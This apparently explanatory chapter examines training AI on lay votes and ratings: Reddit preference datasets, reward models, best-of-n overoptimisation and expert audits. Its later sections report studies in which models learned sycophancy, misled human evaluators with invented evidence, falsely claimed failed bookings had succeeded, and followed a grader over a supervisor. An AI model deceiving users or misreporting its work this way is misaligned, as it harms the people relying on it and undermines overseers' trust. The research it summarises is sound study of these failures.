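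Asking lay people to rate accuracy separately from overall quality only partly solves the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. These answers were no more likely to contain false statements than the others, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers still marked them as less factual. A bad overall impression had affected their judgment of the facts, and a good one could presumably do the same. Crowdworkers who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to the errors they had marked. A developer could therefore get somewhat better preference labels by asking raters to check for errors first, but only for errors they can find.

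## Preference datasets built from votes

Developers can improve future ratings by giving raters better instructions, but they can't improve the votes forum readers have already cast. AI researchers use those votes anyway because there are millions of them and they cost almost nothing to gather.

One early dataset, ELI5 (2019), holds about 270,000 examples from three Reddit forums, with the score of each comment. Scores alone don't show which of two comments readers preferred, because early comments have an advantage. In 2021, for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Anthropic researchers took pairs of Reddit threads that differed only in the last comment and labelled the version whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They combined these pairs with others from Stack Exchange, which made up about 70% of the mixture, and from Wikipedia edits. Training on these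 pairs was only a first stage, and according to Wang and colleagues, it meant that the model needed fewer deliberate human ratings later.

### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

Anthropic didn't publish its Reddit data, but anyone can download the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums (subreddits). Each record holds a post, two top-level comments on it, their scores and posting times, and a label for the comment Reddit users preferred. Each subreddit had at least 100,000 subscribers, and its answers were supposed to have some objective basis.

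Law and medicine make up a small part of the dataset. r/legaladvice supplied 23,287 pairs (6%), r/AskDocs 7,219 (2%) and r/AskVet 3,694 (1%). Cooking and baking account for a quarter of all pairs, and r/AskScienceFiction, where people discuss fictional worlds, supplied more than r/legaladvice and r/AskDocs combined.

To offset the advantage of early answers, SHP includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score was written later than the other or at the same time. The dataset card, the web page that documents SHP, contradicts itself on this rule. Its introduction says that a later comment with a higher score is probably the preferred one, but its list of criteria requires the preferred comment to have been written "no later than" the other. The list must be mistaken, because each record's `seconds_difference` field, which gives the number of seconds from the other comment to the preferred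 one, is never negative. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which used the data, also describes the preferred comment as having more votes without having been visible for longer. A developer who followed the list would collect the pairs that the rule is meant to exclude.

In the earlier example, where the better evening answer lost by 16 votes to 20, the rule drops the pair and so avoids labelling the worse answer as preferred. But it also drops pairs in which the first answer won and was better. The burn case would appear in SHP with ice as the preferred treatment only if the friendly reply about ice was posted after the other reply.

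The rule doesn't remove all luck. A comment written just before a post becomes popular may get more readers than one written an hour earlier. Stanford also acknowledges that visible scores influence later votes.

The winning margin can also be a single vote, such as two net upvotes against one. Stanford suggests that developers may want to train only on pairs where the winner has at least twice the loser's score, but 4 against 2 would pass that test. Because every Reddit comment starts with a score of 1, those scores mean three net upvotes against one. If four people each upvoted one of two equally good comments at random, a three-to-one split would occur half the time.

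### Comments and context that SHP leaves out

SHP leaves out comments by moderators. On r/legaladvice, whose moderators include attorneys, this removes replies from some of the people best qualified to answer. The records also have no field for a commenter's name or credentials, so a model trained on them can't learn that readers trusted a reply because a doctor wrote it.

SHP includes a pair of comments only if both have a score of at least 2, which excludes any comment without a net upvote. If readers of r/AskDocs vote down a suggestion to stop taking a heart medicine, SHP has no record that they rejected it. It also omits a pharmacist's correct warning if nobody upvotes it. Because SHP only compares answers that readers upvoted, an expert audit of its pairs could make votes look better or worse than they are on the forum, depending on whether the dataset leaves out more bad advice that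 readers rejected or more good advice that they overlooked.

Legal and medical answers also lose some of the context needed to judge them:

- SHP excludes posts that the asker edited, so a shop assistant who edits her post to say that she lives in Montana removes the whole thread from the data.
- It excludes the asker's own comments, where people often answer follow-up questions.
- It includes only top-level comments, so a nurse's reply to the advice about ice would be missing even if it had changed people's votes.
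- It removes the web address behind a link but keeps the linked words. "The statute is here" then points nowhere.

The models that Stanford trained on SHP could process only about 500 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Stanford recommends shortening the question to fit and leaving the answers whole. That makes sense for predicting votes on recipes, but shortening a long legal question may remove the fact that decides the case.

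The questions are also unusual. The dataset includes only posts with a score of at least 10, found by starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each subreddit and searching for similar ones. Ordinary questions, such as a routine one about a rash, would rarely score high enough to be included.

### What a model trained on votes predicts

A model trained on all of SHP's training pairs picked the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time on posts it had not seen. The documentation for Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, a smaller model trained on a selection of SHP pairs and some of Anthropic's paid ratings, gives an average of 72.0% and results for each subreddit:

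| Subreddit | Test pairs in SHP | Preferred comment predicted |
|---|---|---|
| r/legaladvice | 1,011 | 79.6% |
| r/AskVet | 224 | 77.0% |
| r/AskHistorians | 164 | 74.8% |
| r/AskEngineers | 2,638 | 71.5% |
| r/AskDocs | 455 | 69.2% |
| r/AskBaking | 1,544 | 66.6% |

These percentages measure how well the model predicts votes. In the invented dismissal case, a model that chose the popular "at will" reply over the one asking which state the woman lived in would be scored as correct. Legal votes are easier to predict from the text, perhaps because popular legal replies resemble one another, so the high figure for r/legaladvice doesn't mean that voters there favour sound legal advice.

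Suppose a model predicts the votes on 80% of legal pairs, and the votes match a lawyer's choice on 60%, as they did for the one law expert in the test by Xu and colleagues. If the model's errors are unrelated to the voters' errors, it will match the lawyer on

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$$

of pairs. The true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on whether the model departs from the votes mostly where they are right or mostly where they are wrong. Nothing in the vote data shows which.

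Stanford warns that the preferred response is "not necessarily the more factual one", because most comments cite no sources. It makes an exception for r/AskHistorians, whose strict moderators expect citations, but that forum supplies less than 1% of the pairs.

The model's 72% accuracy may also be close to the best possible score, because many pairs differ by only a few votes and a second group of voters might have chosen differently. Nobody has measured how often two independent groups of Reddit users would agree on these pairs, so the best possible score is unknown.

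Voters reward some traits that have little to do with good advice. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to find recurring differences between paired answers and describe them in words, then estimated how each difference related to the votes among answers of equal length. They left out questions with objectively correct answers. On Reddit, offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance raised an answer's predicted chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points, using slang by 7, and joking instead of giving advice by 3.

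These are correlations, and an anecdote from someone who has had the same problem can be useful. Rewarding answers without caveats is more worrying in law and medicine, where a careful answer often begins with "it depends". Reddit users also favoured answers that were critical and stressed bad consequences, which fits the finding that bystanders blame posters more readily than posters would like. Paid raters in Anthropic's dataset disliked the jokes and informality that Reddit users rewarded, so these preferences are partly specific to Reddit.

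Movva and colleagues also found that giving their system the question as well as the answers didn't improve its predictions of votes. They suggest that answers usually reveal what the question was. But a system that predicts votes equally well without the question is unlikely to be measuring whether the advice fits the person who asked.

There is some evidence that votes can teach a model to recognize correct answers. Wang and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. They then tested whether each version could pick the correct one of two AI answers in mathematics, science, programming and other tasks with checkable results. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

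| Source of the votes | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Quora | 57.7% |
| Reddit | 59.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.1% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.0% |

The Stack Exchange votes did nearly as well as an existing public reward model, which scored 64.3%. The differences between sites could come from who votes, what people ask or how the sites work.

Larger models learned more from the same votes. As Wang and colleagues added Stack Exchange data, up to 15 million pairs, their smallest model didn't improve on any of the tests with known answers, while the largest, with 72 billion parameters, improved on all of them. A likely reason is that a large model can already identify many of the right answers, so it can learn from the votes that right answers tend to win. If so, voters don't have to supply the facts, but they do have to favour the right answer more often than not, and it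 is uncertain whether they do for credence qualities such as the safety of a treatment.

Models also learn the easy patterns first. Early in training, the model predicted the votes in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. With more data, the 57% figure rose steadily while the 82% figure stayed about the same. A developer with a small set of votes could end up with a reward model that rewards length more than the voters did.

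### AdvisorQA

*AdvisorQA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 10,350 questions about everyday problems, such as how to find out a girlfriend's ring size in secret. Most come from r/LifeProTips. The questions have an average of 8.9 answers each, ranked by votes. The top answer averaged 71 upvotes and the second 32.

Their reward model learns from whole rankings, using the Plackett–Luce model. It gives each answer *a* to a question *q* a score *h*, and treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of a ranking of *K* answers is

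$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \succ \dots \succ a_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{h(q,a_k)}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K}e^{h(q,a_i)}}$$

If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first is ranked top with probability 0.67 and the second beats the third with probability 0.73, so this order has a probability of about 0.49. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

| Judge | Top answer chosen over second | Top answer chosen over last |
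|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54.0% | 66.3% |
| Model trained on the top five answers | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| People | 66.7% | 83.3% |

The people in the last row were ten paid workers from a university's online community, so their results show that one group of lay people often agrees with another. Kim and colleagues treat votes as a good proxy for helpfulness because 67% is close to the top answer's share of the votes for the top two (71 to 32, or 69%). The match is probably a coincidence, since Reddit users can upvote both answers or neither, and the votes also reflect which answer came first. AdvisorQA doesn't have SHP's timing rule. Its reward model predicted the top answer slightly less well when trained on the full rankings, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the advantage of early answers.

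One thread shows how a popular ranking could differ from an expert's. Someone who slept through a 20-minute alarm asked how to train themselves to wake up. The top answer, with 68 upvotes, recommended a very loud alarm with a vibrating pad and an app that tracks sleep. Another user, whose answer got one upvote, guessed that the asker was a teenager, said that trouble waking is normal at that age and advised waiting. Kim and colleagues call this answer irrelevant, but if the guess about age was right, a sleep specialist might think it was the only one that addressed the cause.

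### Unethical advice in AdvisorQA

Kim and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama and Mistral, on AdvisorQA. They first trained the models to imitate the forum's answers (supervised fine-tuning), then applied one of two further methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on the ranked answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a form of RLHF, here using the vote-trained reward model. Training made the models more helpful, as measured by the reward model, and human judges preferred answers produced after DPO or PPO to those produced after imitation alone. But imitation made both models more harmful, and PPO made them even more harmful.

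This could look like proof that popular advice is harmful advice. However, the researchers had deliberately mixed in 1,350 threads from r/UnethicalLifeProTips, a sister forum whose rules permit only unethical tips. These made up 14% of the 9,350 training threads. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues vary that share for the Llama model, which had a harmlessness score of 0.78 before training (higher is safer):

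| Unethical share of training threads | After imitation | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 14% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

One training thread in seven came from a forum for unethical advice. Without those threads, every method made the model safer than it had been before training, so the headline result is poor evidence about votes on ordinary forums.

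PPO also scored 0.03 to 0.08 lower than imitation in every row, including the first, so optimising for predicted votes may have slightly reduced safety even with clean data. But these are single results without margins of error, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the reward model in the first row was trained on unethical threads.

The harmlessness score is also narrower than its name suggests. It comes from a classifier trained to tell the same two forums apart, so a high score mostly means that an answer resembles posts on r/LifeProTips more than posts on r/UnethicalLifeProTips. Training on r/LifeProTips alone would probably raise the score. Harmful advice that is friendly and sincere, such as putting ice on a burn, could still score well.

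### Later uses of vote data

*SHP-2*, Stanford NLP's successor dataset, has about 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites, and still includes r/AskDocs. *VPO* (2024) uses two comments' vote scores to set how strongly a model should prefer one of them, so a win by 127 to 15 no longer counts the same as a win by 16 to 15. This helps with narrow wins but would make matters worse where a large majority shares a misconception. Commercial developers use votes too. Wang and colleagues built their vote-trained model into the process Alibaba's Qwen team uses to train its language models.

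Some researchers now use votes both to train a model and to test it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains models on SHP pairs about academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, then measures their quality with SteamSHP-Large, which was trained on the same dataset. A higher score means the answers look more like comments Reddit users upvote. Even that is uncertain for baking, where SteamSHP-Large picks the less preferred comment a third of the time.

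## Models optimised for lay approval

A reward model can be good enough to sort existing answers and still be a poor target for training. When it ranks forum comments, it scores only what people happened to write. During training, a language model produces many new answers and learns to write more of whatever scores well. If a rare kind of incorrect answer scores well, training can make it common.

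### Picking the best of *n* answers

Best-of-*n* sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The language model writes *n* answers to a question, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose someone asks a model about the burned hand. Of the answers it might write, 60% are correct and score 1. Another 38% are wrong and clumsy and score 0. The last 2% are wrong but very appealing, such as a warm, confident recommendation of ice, and score 2. Given one correct and one wrong answer at random, this reward model scores the correct one higher 95% of the time (38/40), which would be an excellent result for a crowd. With best-of-*n* sampling, the chance that the chosen answer is correct is

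$$0.98^n - 0.38^n$$

The first term is the chance that none of the *n* answers is appealing but wrong. The second term removes the cases where all of them are clumsy.

| Answers written (*n*) | Chosen answer is correct | Average score of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 90% | 1.06 |
| 16 | 72% | 1.28 |
| 64 | 27% | 1.73 |

Choosing from four answers is much more accurate than taking the first one, but choosing from 64 is much less accurate. The score rises throughout the table, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. The decline in accuracy comes entirely from the 2% of answers. If those answers scored below the correct ones, accuracy would approach 100% as *n* grew.

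Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(β*r*), then rescales the results to add up to one. The answer's score is *r*, and β is how hard the developer optimises. In the burn example, 76% of answers would be correct at β = 1, but only 35% at β = 4.

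*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the same rise and fall in an artificial setup. One reward model served as the ground truth and labelled pairs of answers, and a second learned from those labels. When the researchers optimised answers against the second model, the first model's scores rose at first but eventually fell, both with best-of-*n* sampling and with reinforcement learning.

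More labels help, but with diminishing returns. In ten settings with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the largest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that pattern continued, another 500-fold increase would add about three-quarters as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did. Both papers assume that the labels reflect the truth, with at most some random noise. If the voters share a misconception about burns, the reward model will learn that misconception more accurately as more of their labels are collected.

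### Agreeing with the user's mistake

An answer that agrees with a user's mistake may well be among the appealing 2%. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 of Anthropic's paid ratings. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature helped an answer win. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

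The same team then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. To get persuasive replies that agreed with the user, they had a model write 4,096 for each misconception and kept the highest-scoring one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but it scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The bare corrections therefore probably scored so poorly largely because they were brief.

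Similarly, crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction to the agreeable reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves. Someone who did might have been harder to persuade.

In a further test, the team told a model to be sycophantic and generated 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge of truth would have found a truthful reply for about 75% of the misconceptions, but the reply that Claude 2's reward model scored highest was truthful for only about 25%. With an ordinary model and up to 32 replies, however, selecting replies with the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy the team measured. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

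Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for mixed results like these. Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let *U* be the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than this one. Best-of-*N* sampling then changes the rate of agreement by

$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(A,\,U^{N-1})$$

When *N* is large, *U*^(*N*−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers. Optimisation therefore increases sycophancy if agreeable answers are overrepresented among these, and reduces it if corrections are overrepresented.

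To see how often this happens, they took a set of factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-*N* sampling made a model agree more often on those questions and less often on the others. A developer who looked only at the average over all questions could miss the increase.

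Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistaken claim in it. They didn't test this, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant data. An AI grader judged whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with the user. The figures below give the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

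| | Chatbot Arena | Anthropic's ratings | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Visitors who wrote the prompts | Crowdworkers in the role of users | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| High-stakes claims | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

Sharma and colleagues' finding looks less alarming than it did in 2023, because much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, whose visitors preferred agreement most strongly when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. This fits both the conjecture and Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts.

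The datasets contain different questions, so the contrast between them may not be due to who did the rating. The researchers also work for Meta, which trains chatbots on human preferences and so has an interest in whether such data are to blame. Their grader matched human labels on about 92% of 398 examples, but whether a claim about a relationship is "invalid" is partly a matter of opinion.

Replacing people with an AI judge may not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model against AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with playing them down. The team had chosen them because they were likely to have this effect.

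### Raters who become easier to fool

Training could also make mistakes harder for people to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on programming problems and on questions about long stories, all with known correct answers. Ten students who could program in Python judged the programming answers, with ten minutes for each problem. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering judged the story answers, with three minutes for each question. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

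| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Training hardly made the answers more correct, but evaluators approved of them more often. On the stories, the trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote, which would be a serious problem in a field that relies on running code to catch errors.

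The story results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) examined the code and found that the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. They also found that the reward model was never given the story. When they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training against the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

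Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. The programming result may be sounder, although the software also cut off about a third of those prompts. The researchers accept the general claim that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they think the original paper exaggerates the effect.

The faulty version may still be relevant to advice. Without the story in its input, the reward model couldn't reward answers for being correct, only for sounding right. Lay people who rate the safety of a medicine are in much the same position. When Chandna and colleagues used the newer model with the text still missing, accuracy stayed close to guessing but didn't fall.

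Carroll had earlier found more worrying results with user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations covering emotional support, advice about risky choices, travel bookings and politics. Some simulated users gave better ratings to replies that encouraged harmful plans, and the model learned to give such replies. It also learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and gave good ratings when told the booking had succeeded.

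In the emotional support conversations, the team also tested a version where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Average ratings would be unlikely to reveal this, and standard tests for sycophancy often missed it. Extra safety training or filtering by an AI judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The study shows that a model can learn this behaviour even when few users reward it, but not how many real users would, because the researchers wrote the simulated users to be exploitable.

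A capable model might go further and work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership values finishing the task. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

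Late in training, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On some coding tests, the model also increasingly did what its grader rewarded when users or developers wanted something else. The graders were automated, so this is only indirect evidence about lay approval. But a model that follows its grader in this way might give reassurance if it has learned that raters like it, even if it has also learned that its developers want a warning.

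### Training on real users' reactions

In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
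|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In the most extreme cases, it said goodbye turn after turn to users who were still typing. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% increase adds 28 hearts per 100,000 replies. The same change produced roughly 2,000 more replies containing "bye".

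Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues mostly counted closing offers such as "How can I help you further?", but the effect would matter in law if it extends to requests for missing facts. In the dismissal example, the best reply asked which state the woman lived in.

A reward model can also mislead a developer about what users like. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model for user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in a live test, the depth of user engagement fell by 2.9%. The new version had also begun to overuse emojis. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

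This is the same rise and fall as in the burn example, but in a commercial product. The main reward model had learned from trained annotators rather than casual users. Nie and colleagues wanted engagement rather than correct advice, so version 12 failed to do what they built it for. If the goal had been correct advice, no usage figure would have shown that correctness had fallen.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

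The best-known failure in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so the size of that data's effect is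 unknown. Later work offers some support for its suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points.

The tests before release gave little warning:

- Offline tests, which run the model on prepared questions, generally looked good. None of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
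- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were experienced model designers rather than doctors or lawyers, and some were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy.

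OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. In both training and the trial, similar people gave good ratings to agreeable answers they had just received.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users give a thumbs-up within seconds, before anyone can know whether advice to quit a job or confront a relative was wise. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over testers' concerns even when user trials look good.

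### Leaderboards ranked by votes

Companies also compete for approval on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the visitor then votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. Because voters judge answers to their own prompts, the leaderboard measures askers' approval.

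The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Its correction for style, according to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), adds the answers' length and formatting to each comparison:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + w d)}}$$

Here *d* is the difference in style between the two answers and *w* is how much voters reward it. If *wd* is 0.4, the longer of two answers from equally strong models wins 60% of the time, and the correction attributes this advantage to style rather than to the model. *What Wins a Vote?* notes that the correction changed the ranking. But the correction can't remove voters' preference for being agreed with, because an agreeable answer can have the same length and formatting as an honest one.

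Little independent evidence exists on whether experts would vote the same way. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* notes that the paper introducing Chatbot Arena showed its votes agreeing with expert judgment, but the site's creators wrote that paper. Votes could also match expert judgment on a sample of ordinary prompts despite the strong preference for agreement that Meta's team found on moral questions. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that such votes reward perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrain correctness, honesty and safety.

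Companies can also optimise for the leaderboard itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result, according to a summary in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). This is best-of-*n* sampling applied to whole models. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best one will look about 15 points better than it is. If the versions differ, the company will select the one voters like most, whether their reasons are good or bad.

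### The case for user feedback

Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators miss things too. They follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and their priorities may not match users'. Users know what they were trying to do, and some of them are kinds of people, or have purposes, that the researchers never considered.

Meta's character chatbots, for example, often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and the reward model, trained largely on annotators' choices, was biased towards the English replies. Nie and colleagues noticed the problem in real conversations and collected new comparisons to correct it. The failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. Any Hindi speaker could have spotted this fault, and expertise in medicine or law would not have helped.

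OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also says one of the biggest lessons of the GPT-4o episode was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. The company learned this from users rather than testers. OpenAI added that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

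Reactions are also somewhat associated with whether people keep using a chatbot. Han and colleagues found that new users who hearted 10 percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. But people may return to a chatbot that gives them bad advice, so this is better evidence of satisfaction than of benefit.

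Developers rarely train on user feedback alone, and the weight they give it matters. Han and colleagues' chatbot gained about a third as many extra hearts with the smaller weight on hearts as with the larger one, but it lost only a quarter as much helpfulness, and the repeated goodbyes didn't appear. Nie and colleagues used predictions of thumbs-up ratings only to help select training examples, because they found reactions too noisy to be the main target. Seven of the eight versions they released to the public increased engagement. But GPT-4o's thumbs ratings were also just one signal among several, and OpenAI didn't find out that the balance was wrong until after it had released the update.

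## Testing lay preference and combining it with expert judgment

Before training on lay preferences in a field, a developer can compare a sample of them with expert judgments. If three experts each review 1,000 pairs of answers at five minutes per pair, the check takes 250 hours of their time, a small expense for a company that trains large models.

### A test to run before training

1. Collect about 1,000 pairs of answers to questions that people really ask, along with the lay votes or ratings that would become the preference labels. Keep the narrow wins.
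2. Have at least three experts in the exact field judge every pair independently, without seeing the votes or knowing who wrote the answers.
3. Ask them which answer is more correct and, separately, whether following either answer could cause serious harm.
4. Calculate how often the lay choice matches an expert's, and compare this with the agreement ceiling, which is how often two experts match.
5. Repeat the calculation for the pairs in which exactly one answer is dangerous, and report the result separately.

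The last step can change the verdict. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 pairs contain a dangerous answer, and the crowd agrees with the experts on 75% of the other 960 pairs but only 35% of these 40. Overall agreement is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 960 + 0.35 \times 40}{1000} = \frac{734}{1000} = 73.4\%$$

Yet the crowd prefers the dangerous answer in 26 of the 40 pairs. If it had agreed with the experts as often on these pairs as on the rest, overall agreement would have been 75% instead of 73.4%. That gap of 1.6 points would not cause concern, because the sampling error on 1,000 pairs is nearly three points either way.

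Comparing the overall figure with the ceiling also hides the problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed with one another about 84% of the time on whether AI answers were correct. If 84% is the ceiling, the crowd in this example gets 69% of the way from guessing to the ceiling overall, which looks respectable. On the dangerous pairs, the same calculation gives −44%, because the crowd does worse than guessing.

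But forty pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. If the crowd agrees with experts on 14 of them, its true rate of agreement could be from about 22% to 50%. A pilot study of 100 random pairs would contain only about four dangerous ones, so the developer should look for more, such as in questions about drug doses, chest pain or legal deadlines. With 200 dangerous pairs, the margin of error falls to about seven percentage points. The overall figure should still weight these pairs at 4%, their natural share.

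Studies need to ask experts about danger separately because experts' overall preferences also depend on other qualities. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to compare AI answers without knowing which model had written them, and to rate each answer's safety. In 46% of about 5,200 comparisons, the clinician rated the preferred answer no safer than the other. In 4%, the clinician rated it less safe.

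The paper concludes that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but most of the 46% were ties, in which clinicians had to choose on other grounds. When a clinician rated one answer safer, they preferred it about 93% of the time (54 out of 58). That figure may be too high, since a clinician who likes an answer may also rate it as safer. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and safety did.

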